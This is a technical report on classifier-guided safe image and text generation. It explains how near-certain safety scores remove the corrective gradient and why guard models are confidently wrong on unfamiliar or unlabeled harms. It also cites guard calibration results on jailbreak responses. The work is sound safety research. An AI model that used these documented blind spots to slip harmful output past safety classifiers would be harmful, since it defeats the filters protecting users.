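# When a Safety Classifier Is Confidently Wrong: Saturated Confidence in Steered Generation

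## How a classifier steers a generator

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a piece of content, such as an image or a chatbot's reply, is safe. Developers often use these models as filters to block content that scores badly. A classifier can also steer a generator as it produces output. The sampling program uses the classifier's score to find small changes that would make the unfinished output safer, and applies them as it goes. This technique, called classifier guidance, comes from research on diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. Guidance can only be as good as the classifier, and classifiers make mistakes, some with very high confidence.

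### Safety classifiers and their errors

A binary safety classifier first turns the content into a single number, the logit f, which can lie anywhere from very negative to very positive. A high f means "safe" here. The sigmoid function then squashes the logit into a probability:

p = sigmoid(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The classifier's confidence that the content is safe, p, is 0.5 at a logit of 0, 0.88 at 2, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10.

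Many text classifiers are language models. Such a "guard model" answers a question about a text with a word like "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how to turn the model's logits for these two words into a probability of "safe" by normalizing over the pair. With only two labels, this is the same sigmoid as before, where f is the logit for "safe" minus the logit for "unsafe".

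An operator who filters with the classifier picks a threshold and blocks every output with p below it. By convention, harm is the positive finding, so a false positive is a harmless output labeled harmful, and a false negative is a harmful output labeled safe. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCG* that NudeNet, a nudity detector researchers commonly use to grade safety methods, frequently produces false positives on benign or partially exposed images. Liu and colleagues warn that guard models are especially prone to error on content unlike their training data. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but a threshold high enough to block a harmful output with p = 0.9999 would also block nearly everything else.

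Whether a p of 0.9999 deserves any trust is a matter of calibration. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct at that confidence, so that, in the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, about 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 turn out right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and computes

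ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. ("Confidence" in this formula means the probability of whichever label the classifier chose. For an output that it labels safe, that is simply p.) Suppose 800 of 1,000 predictions average 0.98 in confidence but only 90% are correct, while the other 200 average 0.70 and 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074, or 7.4%.

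Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes confident errors. If it labels 10,000 outputs safe at a confidence of 0.99, about 100 of them are harmful. The ECE averages over all predictions, so it can be low even when the classifier badly misjudges a small group of outputs.

### Gradients with respect to an output

To steer a generator, a classifier must provide a direction for changing the output as well as a classification. This direction comes from a gradient.

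A digital image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three color values per pixel, is a list of 786,432 numbers. If one of them, say the red value of a pixel near the center, increases by a tiny amount while the rest stay fixed, the classifier's logit f moves slightly up or down. The change in f divided by the change in the red value is the partial derivative of f with respect to that number. The gradient of f with respect to the image, ∇f, is the list of all 786,432 partial derivatives. Changing every number in proportion to its own partial derivative raises f faster than any other change of the same overall size. One can take the gradient of any quantity the classifier computes, and guidance uses the gradient of log p.

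Both training and guidance use backpropagation to compute a gradient. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights so that it classifies a given set of images better, while guidance keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the image.

A gradient has a length as well as a direction. Where even a sizeable nudge to the input barely changes the function's value, the gradient's length is close to zero, so a step proportional to the gradient is tiny.

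### Diffusion sampling

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (Chang, Koulieris and colleagues, 2023) divides diffusion models into a forward process, a reverse process and a sampling process. The forward process involves no learning. It gradually adds random noise to a real training image until almost nothing of the picture remains. For the reverse process, developers train a neural network to predict the noise in an image, given the noisy image and its noise level. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.

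Sampling uses the trained network to generate a new image. It starts from pure noise, written x_T. The network estimates the noise in x_T, and the sampler removes a small part of it, usually adding a little new noise as well. The result, x_(T−1), is slightly less noisy. The sampler feeds it back into the network and repeats the step until it reaches a clean image, x_0. Rough shapes form before fine detail. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps for most of their images, and as few as 25 with a faster sampler.

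Each step is again based on a gradient. Let p(x) be the probability density of images under the model, so that a plausible photograph has a high p(x) and static has a low one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image as showing how to nudge a sample toward more likely regions. Researchers call this gradient the score of p(x), which is unrelated to the score that a classifier gives. It can be computed from the denoising network's output with little extra computation, by reversing the sign of the predicted noise and dividing by a factor that depends on the noise level.

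### The guidance rule

An unguided model draws from p(x), all the images it has learned to make, harmful ones included. What a safety-minded developer wants is a draw from p(x | safe), the images given that they are safe. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | safe) = p(x) × p(safe | x) / p(safe)

Here p(safe | x) is exactly the quantity that a safety classifier estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to x then removes log p(safe), the overall share of safe images, because it does not depend on the particular image. What remains is the guidance rule:

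∇ log p(x | safe) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(safe | x)

The score of the safe images is the score of all images plus the gradient of the classifier's log-probability. The sampler can therefore add this gradient to the diffusion model's score at each denoising step, without anyone retraining the generator.

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced diffusion models and showed how to steer them by multiplying a model's distribution by a second function. If that function is smooth, it only shifts the mean of each small denoising step. They used this method to fill in a missing patch in a photograph of tree bark. Dhariwal and Nichol later used an image classifier as the second function and applied the method at scale to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in labeled classes. People now use "classifier guidance" to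 mean their version.

Their derivation has a detail that matters for everything that follows. Each denoising step draws the next image from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ (its spread). Since the step is small, Dhariwal and Nichol replace the classifier's log-probability near μ with a straight-line approximation, that is, a constant plus a slope. The constant affects all candidate images equally and drops out. The slope moves the mean from μ to

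μ + s × Σ × ∇ log p(safe | x)

The original formulation uses an arbitrary class label, which here is "safe". The sampler uses only how the log of the classifier's confidence changes from one image to its neighbors, not the confidence itself.

The guidance scale, s, sets how strongly the classifier steers the generator. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that with s = 1 and accurate models, the procedure approximately samples from the conditional distribution given by Bayes' rule. Using a larger s amounts to raising p(safe | x) to the power s. An image with p = 0.9 has three times the weight of an equally plausible one with p = 0.3 when s = 1, and about 59,000 times when s = 10.

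A guidance scale of 1, the theoretically correct value, was too weak in practice. When Dhariwal and Nichol used it to guide an unconditional ImageNet model, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. At scale 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100%, and a request for Pembroke Welsh corgis produced far more recognizable corgis. The FID, a measure of distance from real photographs on which lower is better, fell from 33.0 to 12.0. But the images became less varied, with recall, roughly the share of real images that the generator's range covers, dropping from 0.65 to 0.44. Raising the scale also multiplies whatever gradient the classifier supplies.

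The image is heavily noisy for most of the process, and an ordinary classifier is not trained on such inputs. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on images at every noise level. Lai and colleagues note that this training is expensive, that heavily corrupted images are hard to classify, and that a separately trained classifier may not fit the distribution the diffusion model has learned. A common alternative is to have the diffusion model estimate the finished image from the current noisy one, then apply an existing classifier to the estimate. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) does this with frozen general-purpose models. It also subtracts the gradient of log p(unsafe concept | x), whereas the rule above adds the gradient of log p(safe | x). For a binary classifier, the two updates point in the same direction but differ in size.

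Most image generators today use *classifier-free guidance* to follow text prompts instead. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced this method, which compares the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the prompt. It works only if the generator's training included the condition used to guide it. A developer can add a separate classifier to a finished generator without retraining the generator, so classifier guidance remains attractive for safety.

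The system of Kil and colleagues, a current example, steers Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, away from nudity. At each denoising step, a classifier is applied to the latent, the compressed version of the image that the generator works on, to measure how strongly it activates the harmful class. If the measure exceeds a threshold, the sampler adds the gradient of log p(safe), subtracts a multiple of the gradient of log p(harmful), and concentrates this guidance on the regions that seem responsible for the activation. Otherwise, the step proceeds without guidance. This avoids needlessly distorting harmless images, but it also leaves an image uncorrected whenever the classifier detects nothing harmful in it.

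### Three uses of a verifier's score

A classifier's score can be used to steer a generator, train it, or select among its outputs. In this report, a verifier is any model that scores outputs for one of these purposes. *CoDe* (2025), a paper on controlling diffusion models, sorts existing methods along these lines.

Steering uses the verifier's gradient to change an output while the generator is producing it. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and requires a differentiable verifier.

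In training, the verifier's score serves as a reward, and the generator's weights change so that high-scoring outputs become more common. For language models, the verifier is typically a reward model trained on human preferences. For diffusion models, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) distinguishes two variants. Reinforcement learning treats denoising as a series of decisions and needs only the reward's value. Direct backpropagation sends the reward's gradient back through the whole denoising chain, so the slope matters here too.

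In selection, also called best-of-n, the generator produces several finished outputs and the verifier picks the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on the ranking of the scores and uses no gradients.

The same mistake can therefore do different kinds of damage, depending on the method. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful image a p of 0.9999. In selection, that image is chosen over a harmless one at 0.95. In reinforcement learning, it receives nearly the highest possible reward. Steering depends on the classifier's gradient around the image rather than on the value 0.9999, and that gradient is the only part of the guidance rule that carries information about safety.

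## How near-certainty removes the correction

The correction that a safety classifier applies to a generator's output is the gradient of the classifier's logit times a multiplier that depends only on the classifier's confidence. As its confidence that an output is safe approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 0. The classifier then leaves harmless outputs almost unchanged, as it should, but it also barely changes harmful outputs with the same score.

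### The factor 1 − p

The confidence p is the sigmoid of the logit f, so its logarithm is

log p = −log(1 + e^(−f))

Differentiating with respect to f gives

d(log p) / df = e^(−f) / (1 + e^(−f)) = 1 − p

and, by the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the output x is

∇ log p(safe | x) = (1 − p) × ∇f

Here ∇f gives the direction of the change, and 1 − p, the probability the classifier assigns to "harmful", scales its size. The last column of the table below gives the guidance scale s that would make the change as large as it is for an output at logit 0 with s = 1, assuming ∇f has the same magnitude at both points.

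| Logit f | Confidence p | Factor 1 − p | Scale needed to match logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 11,000 |

Beyond a logit of about 3, the factor is close to e^(−f), so each further point of logit removes about 63% of the remaining push. Classifiers with many classes behave the same way, because their gradient is 1 − p times the difference between the intended class's logit gradient and a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients.

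In the 16-bit arithmetic that many image generators use, any p above about 0.9998 (a logit of roughly 8.3) rounds to exactly 1. Code that computes p and then takes its logarithm therefore returns a gradient of zero. Computing log p directly from f avoids the rounding, but at logit 10 the sampler still receives less than a twenty-thousandth of ∇f.

Raising the guidance scale is a poor remedy, because the same s normally applies to every output. A scale of 11,000 would restore the push at logit 10 but also multiply the push on an undecided output by 11,000. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, show that excessive guidance can drive samples toward the wrong classes even when the class probabilities are exact. In their example, the data form three bell-shaped clusters in a row, and the guidance aims at the middle one. Moderate guidance packs the samples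 more tightly around its center, but very strong guidance splits them into two groups and drives them toward the outer clusters. The split comes from moving in steps of finite size, and with smaller steps it appears only at a much greater guidance strength.

### When a vanishing push is correct

If p is the true probability that an output is safe, the push should vanish where p is 1 throughout a region. By Bayes' rule, the density of safe images is proportional to p(x) × p(safe | x). In such a region p(safe | x) is 1, so the density of safe images is proportional to the density of all images. The two scores are therefore equal, and the right correction is zero.

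*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses the true probability of safety for an unfinished image as the average safety of the finished images that the generator could still reach from the current noisy one. If 9,999 in 10,000 of those are harmless, the generator needs almost no steering.

Wu and colleagues confirm mathematically that the push vanishes even without a neural network. They study mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, for which a formula gives the exact probability q that a point belongs to the intended cluster, and the push toward that cluster still carries the factor 1 − q. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) study how to steer a sampler away from a forbidden class. They likewise conclude that the push should depend on the class's probability, and should be strong where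 the class is nearly certain and very weak where it is improbable.

The argument also applies to text. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) guide a language model through reasoning problems with a verifier that estimates whether each step is correct. Without using gradients, their method proposes candidate next steps and accepts or rejects them at random, favoring those with high scores. It aims to sample solutions in proportion to P × V^α, where P is the language model's probability for a solution, V is the verifier's probability that the solution is correct, and α acts as the guidance scale. If V is the true probability and α = 1, the target distribution is exactly the distribution of the model's solutions given that they are correct.

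Fadeeva and colleagues also bound how much an imperfect verifier can distort the result. If the logarithm of its score is always within δ of the logarithm of the true probability, the distribution it produces differs from the ideal one by at most tanh(αδ/2), measured by the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. A verifier that scores a solution 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9999 has a δ of about 0.01, and with α = 1 the limit is 0.005. A score of 0.9999 for a solution whose true probability is 0.0001 gives a δ of 9.2 and a limit of 0.9998, which offers almost no protection because the largest possible difference is 1. One confident error is therefore enough to make the bound useless, although the actual distortion depends on how often the generator produces such solutions.

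A harmful output therefore escapes correction when the classifier is both wrong about it and saturated. If the classifier gives a harmful image p = 0.6, it is wrong, but the factor is 0.4 and the push continues. A harmless image at p = 0.9999 gets almost no push and needs none. But a classifier can also give a harmful image 0.9999, for example when the input is unfamiliar, and the sampler then leaves the image uncorrected because it has no other information about it.

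### Five steering signals

The log-probability is the standard choice, but a developer can differentiate other quantities that the same classifier computes. For a binary classifier, their gradients all lie along ∇f and differ in the factor that multiplies it. The threshold gate in the table uses the gradient of log p(safe) until p reaches 0.9 and applies no gradient after that.

| Signal | Factor on ∇f | f = −5 | f = 0 | f = 5 | f = 10 | Push on outputs correctly scored as safe |
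|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p(safe) | 1 − p | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | Almost none |
| p(safe) | p(1 − p) | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | Almost none |
| −log p(harmful) | p | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | The strongest of all |
| Raw logit f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same as on any other output |
| Threshold gate | 1 − p, then 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None |

Steering by p(safe) provides almost no correction when p(safe) is near 0 or near 1. At a logit of −5, the classifier is nearly certain that the image is harmful, yet the gradient is about 150 times weaker than that of log p(safe). Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by p(safe), which restores the correction when p(safe) is small but still leaves almost none when p(safe) is near 1.

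The logarithm also makes the score's values matter, so ranking outputs correctly is not enough. Squaring every score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles the gradient of the logarithm. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* accordingly warns that guidance by the log of a safety score assumes the score is proportional to the true probability of safety.

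**Avoiding the harmful class.** Subtracting the gradient of log p(harmful) reverses the pattern, even though it seems like the same instruction. The push is weakest on images the classifier is confident are harmful and strongest on those it is confident are safe. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* uses this form. Negative prompting, a common technique in which the user names unwanted content and the sampler moves away from it, in effect uses it too.

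This rule does push a confident miss, but it also pushes every harmless image. Koulischer and colleagues observe that negative prompting amounts to dividing p(x) by a power of the probability of the forbidden class. The result grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, and may not be a valid distribution. In a one-dimensional test with exact probabilities, negative prompting failed to reproduce the target distribution. They also tried it on Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "English breakfast". The sampler removed the egg when "egg" was the negative prompt, but when the negative prompt was the view of a skyline, which was not in the picture, it altered unrelated details such as a teacup. These changes served no purpose, although the altered images still matched the prompt and the test covered only five prompts.

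Their remedy is to multiply the push by the odds of the forbidden class. In this report's notation, where p is the probability of "safe", those odds are (1 − p)/p, and

((1 − p) / p) × p × ∇f = (1 − p) × ∇f

This is the gradient of log p(safe) again. The corrected method left the breakfast nearly unchanged when the negative prompt was irrelevant, and it would leave a confident miss unchanged for the same reason. It also has a weakness at the other extreme. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that the odds become extremely sensitive to the probability when the forbidden class is almost certain. The odds are 99 at a probability of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999, so a small error in the estimated probability can change the push tenfold.

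For a binary classifier, the raw logit f equals log p(safe) − log p(harmful), so steering by f gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, and the factor never shrinks. In the rule that Kil and colleagues apply once they detect harm, the factor is 1 − p + λp, where λ is the weight on avoiding the harmful class.

The drawback is that guidance by the logit keeps pushing however safe the classifier already rates an output. It weights each output by the odds of safety raised to the power s, which has no upper limit, whereas guidance by log p(safe) weights it by p^s, which cannot exceed 1. With s = 1, an output at logit 10 counts 148 times as much as an equally plausible one at logit 5, although the classifier's probabilities of safety for the two differ by less than one percentage point. The sampler will favor whatever features raise the logit, long after they have stopped making much difference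 to safety.

Some systems switch guidance off once an output looks good enough. In *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024), the sampler estimates the finished image at each step and guides only while the classifier's probability for the desired class is below a threshold τ. According to *SP-Guard* (2025), Safe Latent Diffusion guides only when the generation is heading toward an unsafe concept.

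Gating does no harm when a safe output passes. When a harmful output passes at logit 10, gating removes only a negligible push. It does more harm just above the threshold. With a gate at 0.9, a harmful image at p = 0.92 gets no correction, whereas guidance on log p(safe) would have supplied a factor of 0.08, which an ordinary guidance scale of 10 turns into a substantial correction.

### When the logit's gradient is flat or wrong

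Removing the factor 1 − p helps only if ∇f is itself useful. If the logit is flat around an output, every signal in the table is close to zero, including the raw logit. This may happen, for example, because the classifier caps its scores or because the features it relies on do not respond to small changes in the pixels. A very steep logit can partly offset saturation, but to offset it fully at logit 10, it would have to be about 11,000 times as steep as at logit 0.

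The gradient can also point the wrong way. Training adjusts the probabilities a classifier gives to examples, but does not directly constrain how those probabilities change between neighboring images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

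*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* uses a simulated classifier in 50 dimensions to show that probabilities can be accurate while their gradient is not. The true probability of the target class varies smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the researchers added a ripple to it with a height of 1/n and a frequency proportional to n. A low ripple barely changes the probabilities, but if it is fine enough it can completely change their gradient. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the error in the probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the probabilities still improved, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

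The same paper proves that if a classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities, small errors in its probabilities guarantee small errors in its gradients. The authors caution that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions for this result. The guarantee also applies only to the average error over outputs in the target class. When that class is "safe", an unquestionably harmful finished image has no weight in the average, so a classifier could satisfy the bound and still have a useless gradient at harmful images it confidently labels safe.

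### Corrections at earlier steps

Guidance may have changed an image earlier in sampling even if the finished image has a saturated score. Sampling begins with noise, which doesn't reveal what the picture will contain. Koulischer and colleagues note that at this stage the probability of a class is its overall frequency. If 10% of a generator's images are harmful, a well-calibrated classifier starts at p = 0.9, and the factor starts at 0.1 rather than 0.000045.

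The push therefore acts only until the classifier becomes nearly certain. *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (2022) describes guidance that is noticeable on the noisiest images but fades while fine detail is still missing. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025), the most confident quarter of samples stayed near full confidence for most of sampling. Both papers concern ordinary image classes, where early certainty makes images less realistic.

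The early push may divert some harmful images that the classifier would otherwise miss, because while still noisy they resemble content it recognizes as harmful. But if the classifier rates a certain kind of harmful image as safe at every noise level, no step pushes specifically against it.

### What stronger guidance can and cannot repair

To see how saturation affects a whole run, suppose that 10% of a generator's outputs are harmful. The safety classifier gives every harmless output a p near 1, 95% of the harmful outputs a p near 0, and the remaining 5% a p near 1. Out of 100 outputs, on average, 90 are harmless, 9.5 are harmful and recognized, and 0.5 are harmful and missed.

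Ideal guidance samples each output in proportion to p(x) × p(safe | x)^s. The 9.5 recognized outputs have a weight near 0 and disappear. The others have a weight near 1 and stay. The share of harmful outputs is then

0.5 / (90 + 0.5) = 0.55%

This is an eighteenfold improvement on the original 10%, and guidance achieves all of it at s = 1. Raising s further changes nothing, because 1 to any power is 1 and 0 to any positive power is 0.

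The harmful share would be much smaller if the classifier made the same mistakes with less confidence. If it had scored the missed outputs 0.6, their weight at s = 10 would be 0.6^10, or about 0.006, and the harmful share would fall to about 0.003%. The next table gives the share for several scores, with the harmless outputs still scored near 1.

| Score of the missed outputs | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
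|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.50% | 0.19% | 0.00001% |
| 0.99 | 0.55% | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| 0.9999 | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

All four classifiers make the same errors at a threshold of 0.5, so comparing their accuracy would not distinguish them. Stronger guidance corrects only the errors made with low confidence. Halving the weight of misses scored at 0.9999 would take a guidance scale of about 6,900. A scale of 10 worked so well for Dhariwal and Nichol's corgi images because, at scale 1, their classifier still gave the finished images intermediate probabilities, which left a large gradient to multiply.

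Stronger guidance can even increase the harmful share, because it reduces the weight of harmless outputs with slightly lower scores while the misses near 1 keep their full weight. Suppose that the classifier scores a third of the harmless outputs at 0.9. At s = 10, these 30 outputs count for only about 10.5, and the harmful share rises to 0.70%. It approaches 0.83% as s grows.

Real samplers only approximate the ideal distribution. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof by Chao and colleagues that multiplying the classifier's gradient by an s other than 1 does not generally correspond to a valid probability density. For an unfinished image, the ideal push is the gradient of the log of the average p^s over its possible completions, but the sampler uses s times the gradient of the log of the average p. With s above 1, the sampler may push early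 images harder than the ideal requires, away from regions where the classifier would reject many of the completions. This would also make any misses in those regions rarer. The 0.55% is exact for the ideal distribution but only a guide to what a real sampler would do.

Steering by the raw logit could bring the harmful share below 0.55%, because the logit still distinguishes between outputs whose probabilities are all close to 1. Suppose the harmless outputs have a logit of 10 and the misses a logit of 8. Their probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.9997, so log p(safe) is almost the same for both. Under the raw logit with s = 1, each miss counts e^(−2), or 0.14, times as much as a harmless output, and the harmful share falls to 0.075%. But if the misses have a logit of 12, each counts 7.4 times as much and the share rises to 3.9%. If both groups have the same logit, the share stays at 0.55% whatever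 function of the logit the developer chooses. In all three cases, the sampler pushes on 180 harmless outputs for every miss.

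## Why classifiers are sure about outputs they get wrong

Neural networks are often highly confident in predictions that are wrong. Ordinary training encourages this, and unfamiliar inputs and gaps in the labels make it worse. Rescaling the scores can correct the average confidence, but it cannot identify which confident predictions are wrong.

### Training rewards ever-larger logits

Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For an example labeled safe, this loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the logit f has size 1 − p, the same factor that scales guidance. This factor never quite reaches zero, so training keeps raising f even when the classifier already labels the example correctly. The loss is 0.0067 at a logit of 5 and about 150 times lower, 0.000045, at a logit of 10, although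 both logits give the correct label.

A large network can learn to classify almost all of its training examples correctly. Guo and colleagues point out that training can then still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. One easy way to do this is to enlarge the last layer's weights, which scales up the logits for all inputs, including new ones that the network gets wrong.

In one training run by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images rose. The network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it chose the right class more often. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on this dataset, against 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks with a weaker penalty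 on large weights, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, in the theory of simpler models, calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added.

Guard models may have a further problem because their training focuses on predicting a single word, the verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that a model can predict this word from a few telltale phrases without using the rest of the text. They gave prompts to several guard models a tenth at a time and recomputed the verdict after each addition. The probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared.

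If a guard relies on such fragments, it may classify harmful text without them as safe. Liu and colleagues gave guard models a single space as input. WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, and Llama Guard 2 put it at 98.9%. A blank input is harmless, but these scores suggest that some guards assign a very high probability to "safe" unless they detect a sign of harm. One version of Aegis Guard, however, put the probability at only 29%.

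### Unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type, become more confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

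When we multiply an input by an ever larger factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and convex. Within that region, the difference between any two logits changes linearly with α, so one class's logit grows steadily relative to the others and its probability approaches 1, except in special cases such as two classes with identical slopes. For a binary safety classifier, this means f goes to plus or minus infinity. The theorem does not determine which, so the classifier may confidently label a distant input "safe" or "harmful".

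The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It also does not cover guard models based on transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. Normally trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. The effect was weaker but still large on real photographs. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

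To fix this, they trained the network to give every class the same probability on noise images and on the variations of those images that most raise its confidence. This lowered average confidence to 0.26 on house numbers, but it stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding an extra class that dominates the others far from the training data. Neither method offers much protection against a harmful picture that closely resembles ordinary harmless ones.

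A generator's outputs differ from a classifier's training data in less extreme ways. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested image safety classifiers on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some AI-generated. The AI-generated images tended to be noisier and more complex, and NudeNet and another detector trained only on real-world images did worse on them. Artistic depictions of unsafe content and grids of pictures were among the causes of error.

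In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that such a shift can destroy accuracy without lowering confidence much. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. When they added random noise to the embeddings, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. The noise changed the sign of many logits but did not systematically shrink them, so the sigmoid still returned probabilities near 0 or 1.

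The experiment is better evidence for this mechanism than for how often it occurs. The noise was artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that real model updates may behave differently. They also describe the noise as shifting the embedding by about 2% of its length, but their formula for Gaussian noise adds an error of that size to each of roughly 900 coordinates, making the total shift about 60% of the length.

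A guard model's calibration also varies with which model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues tested guards on ten language models' responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The original Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to 49.4% on Solar's. Its developers had trained it on responses from their own Llama models, which may explain part of the difference. But WildGuard's training responses came from a wider range of models, and its ECE still ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's.

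### Harms missing from the labels

A classifier may also pass a harmful output because its training labels didn't count that kind of harm. A nudity detector that gives a picture of a beating a high safety score is working as trained. If the training data included such pictures, cross-entropy raised their logits along with those of other "safe" examples. Otherwise, the score depends on which other training examples the picture resembles.

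Qu and colleagues tested image classifiers on 11 categories of unsafe content, but most of the conventional classifiers covered only some of those categories. The conventional classifiers were best at sexual and shocking images, with an average F1 score close to 0.8. F1 combines the share of harmful items found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For hate, harassment and self-harm, the average was below 0.6. Even GPT-4V, a general-purpose model and the strongest in the test, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

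*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same problem in text by running ten open models on identical items from several safety benchmarks. ShieldGemma, a guard model whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose language model that Hu used as a moderator, passed a statement, containing no slurs or profanity, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

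Calibration tests that use the same incomplete labels cannot reveal such errors, because they count a confident miss as a correct prediction. Better labels can be hard to obtain. The annotators of UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues provides a baseline for nine guard models across 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on models' responses, at 11.4%. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

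Lek and colleagues measured newer guards on seven benchmarks in 2026. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates the probability of the text given each label, safe or unsafe, instead of predicting a verdict directly. Its logit is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The table gives averages for LLaDA-Guard and four other models. Lower cross-entropy is better, and confident errors raise it the most.

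| Guard model | Released | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 8.8% | 0.33 |

The two guards from 2025 were worse calibrated than the two from 2024. LLaDA-Guard was the best calibrated, but its base model and training data also differ from the others', so its new method may not be the only reason. Lek and colleagues compared their method with ordinary verdict prediction using the same weights, but only for detection, not calibration.

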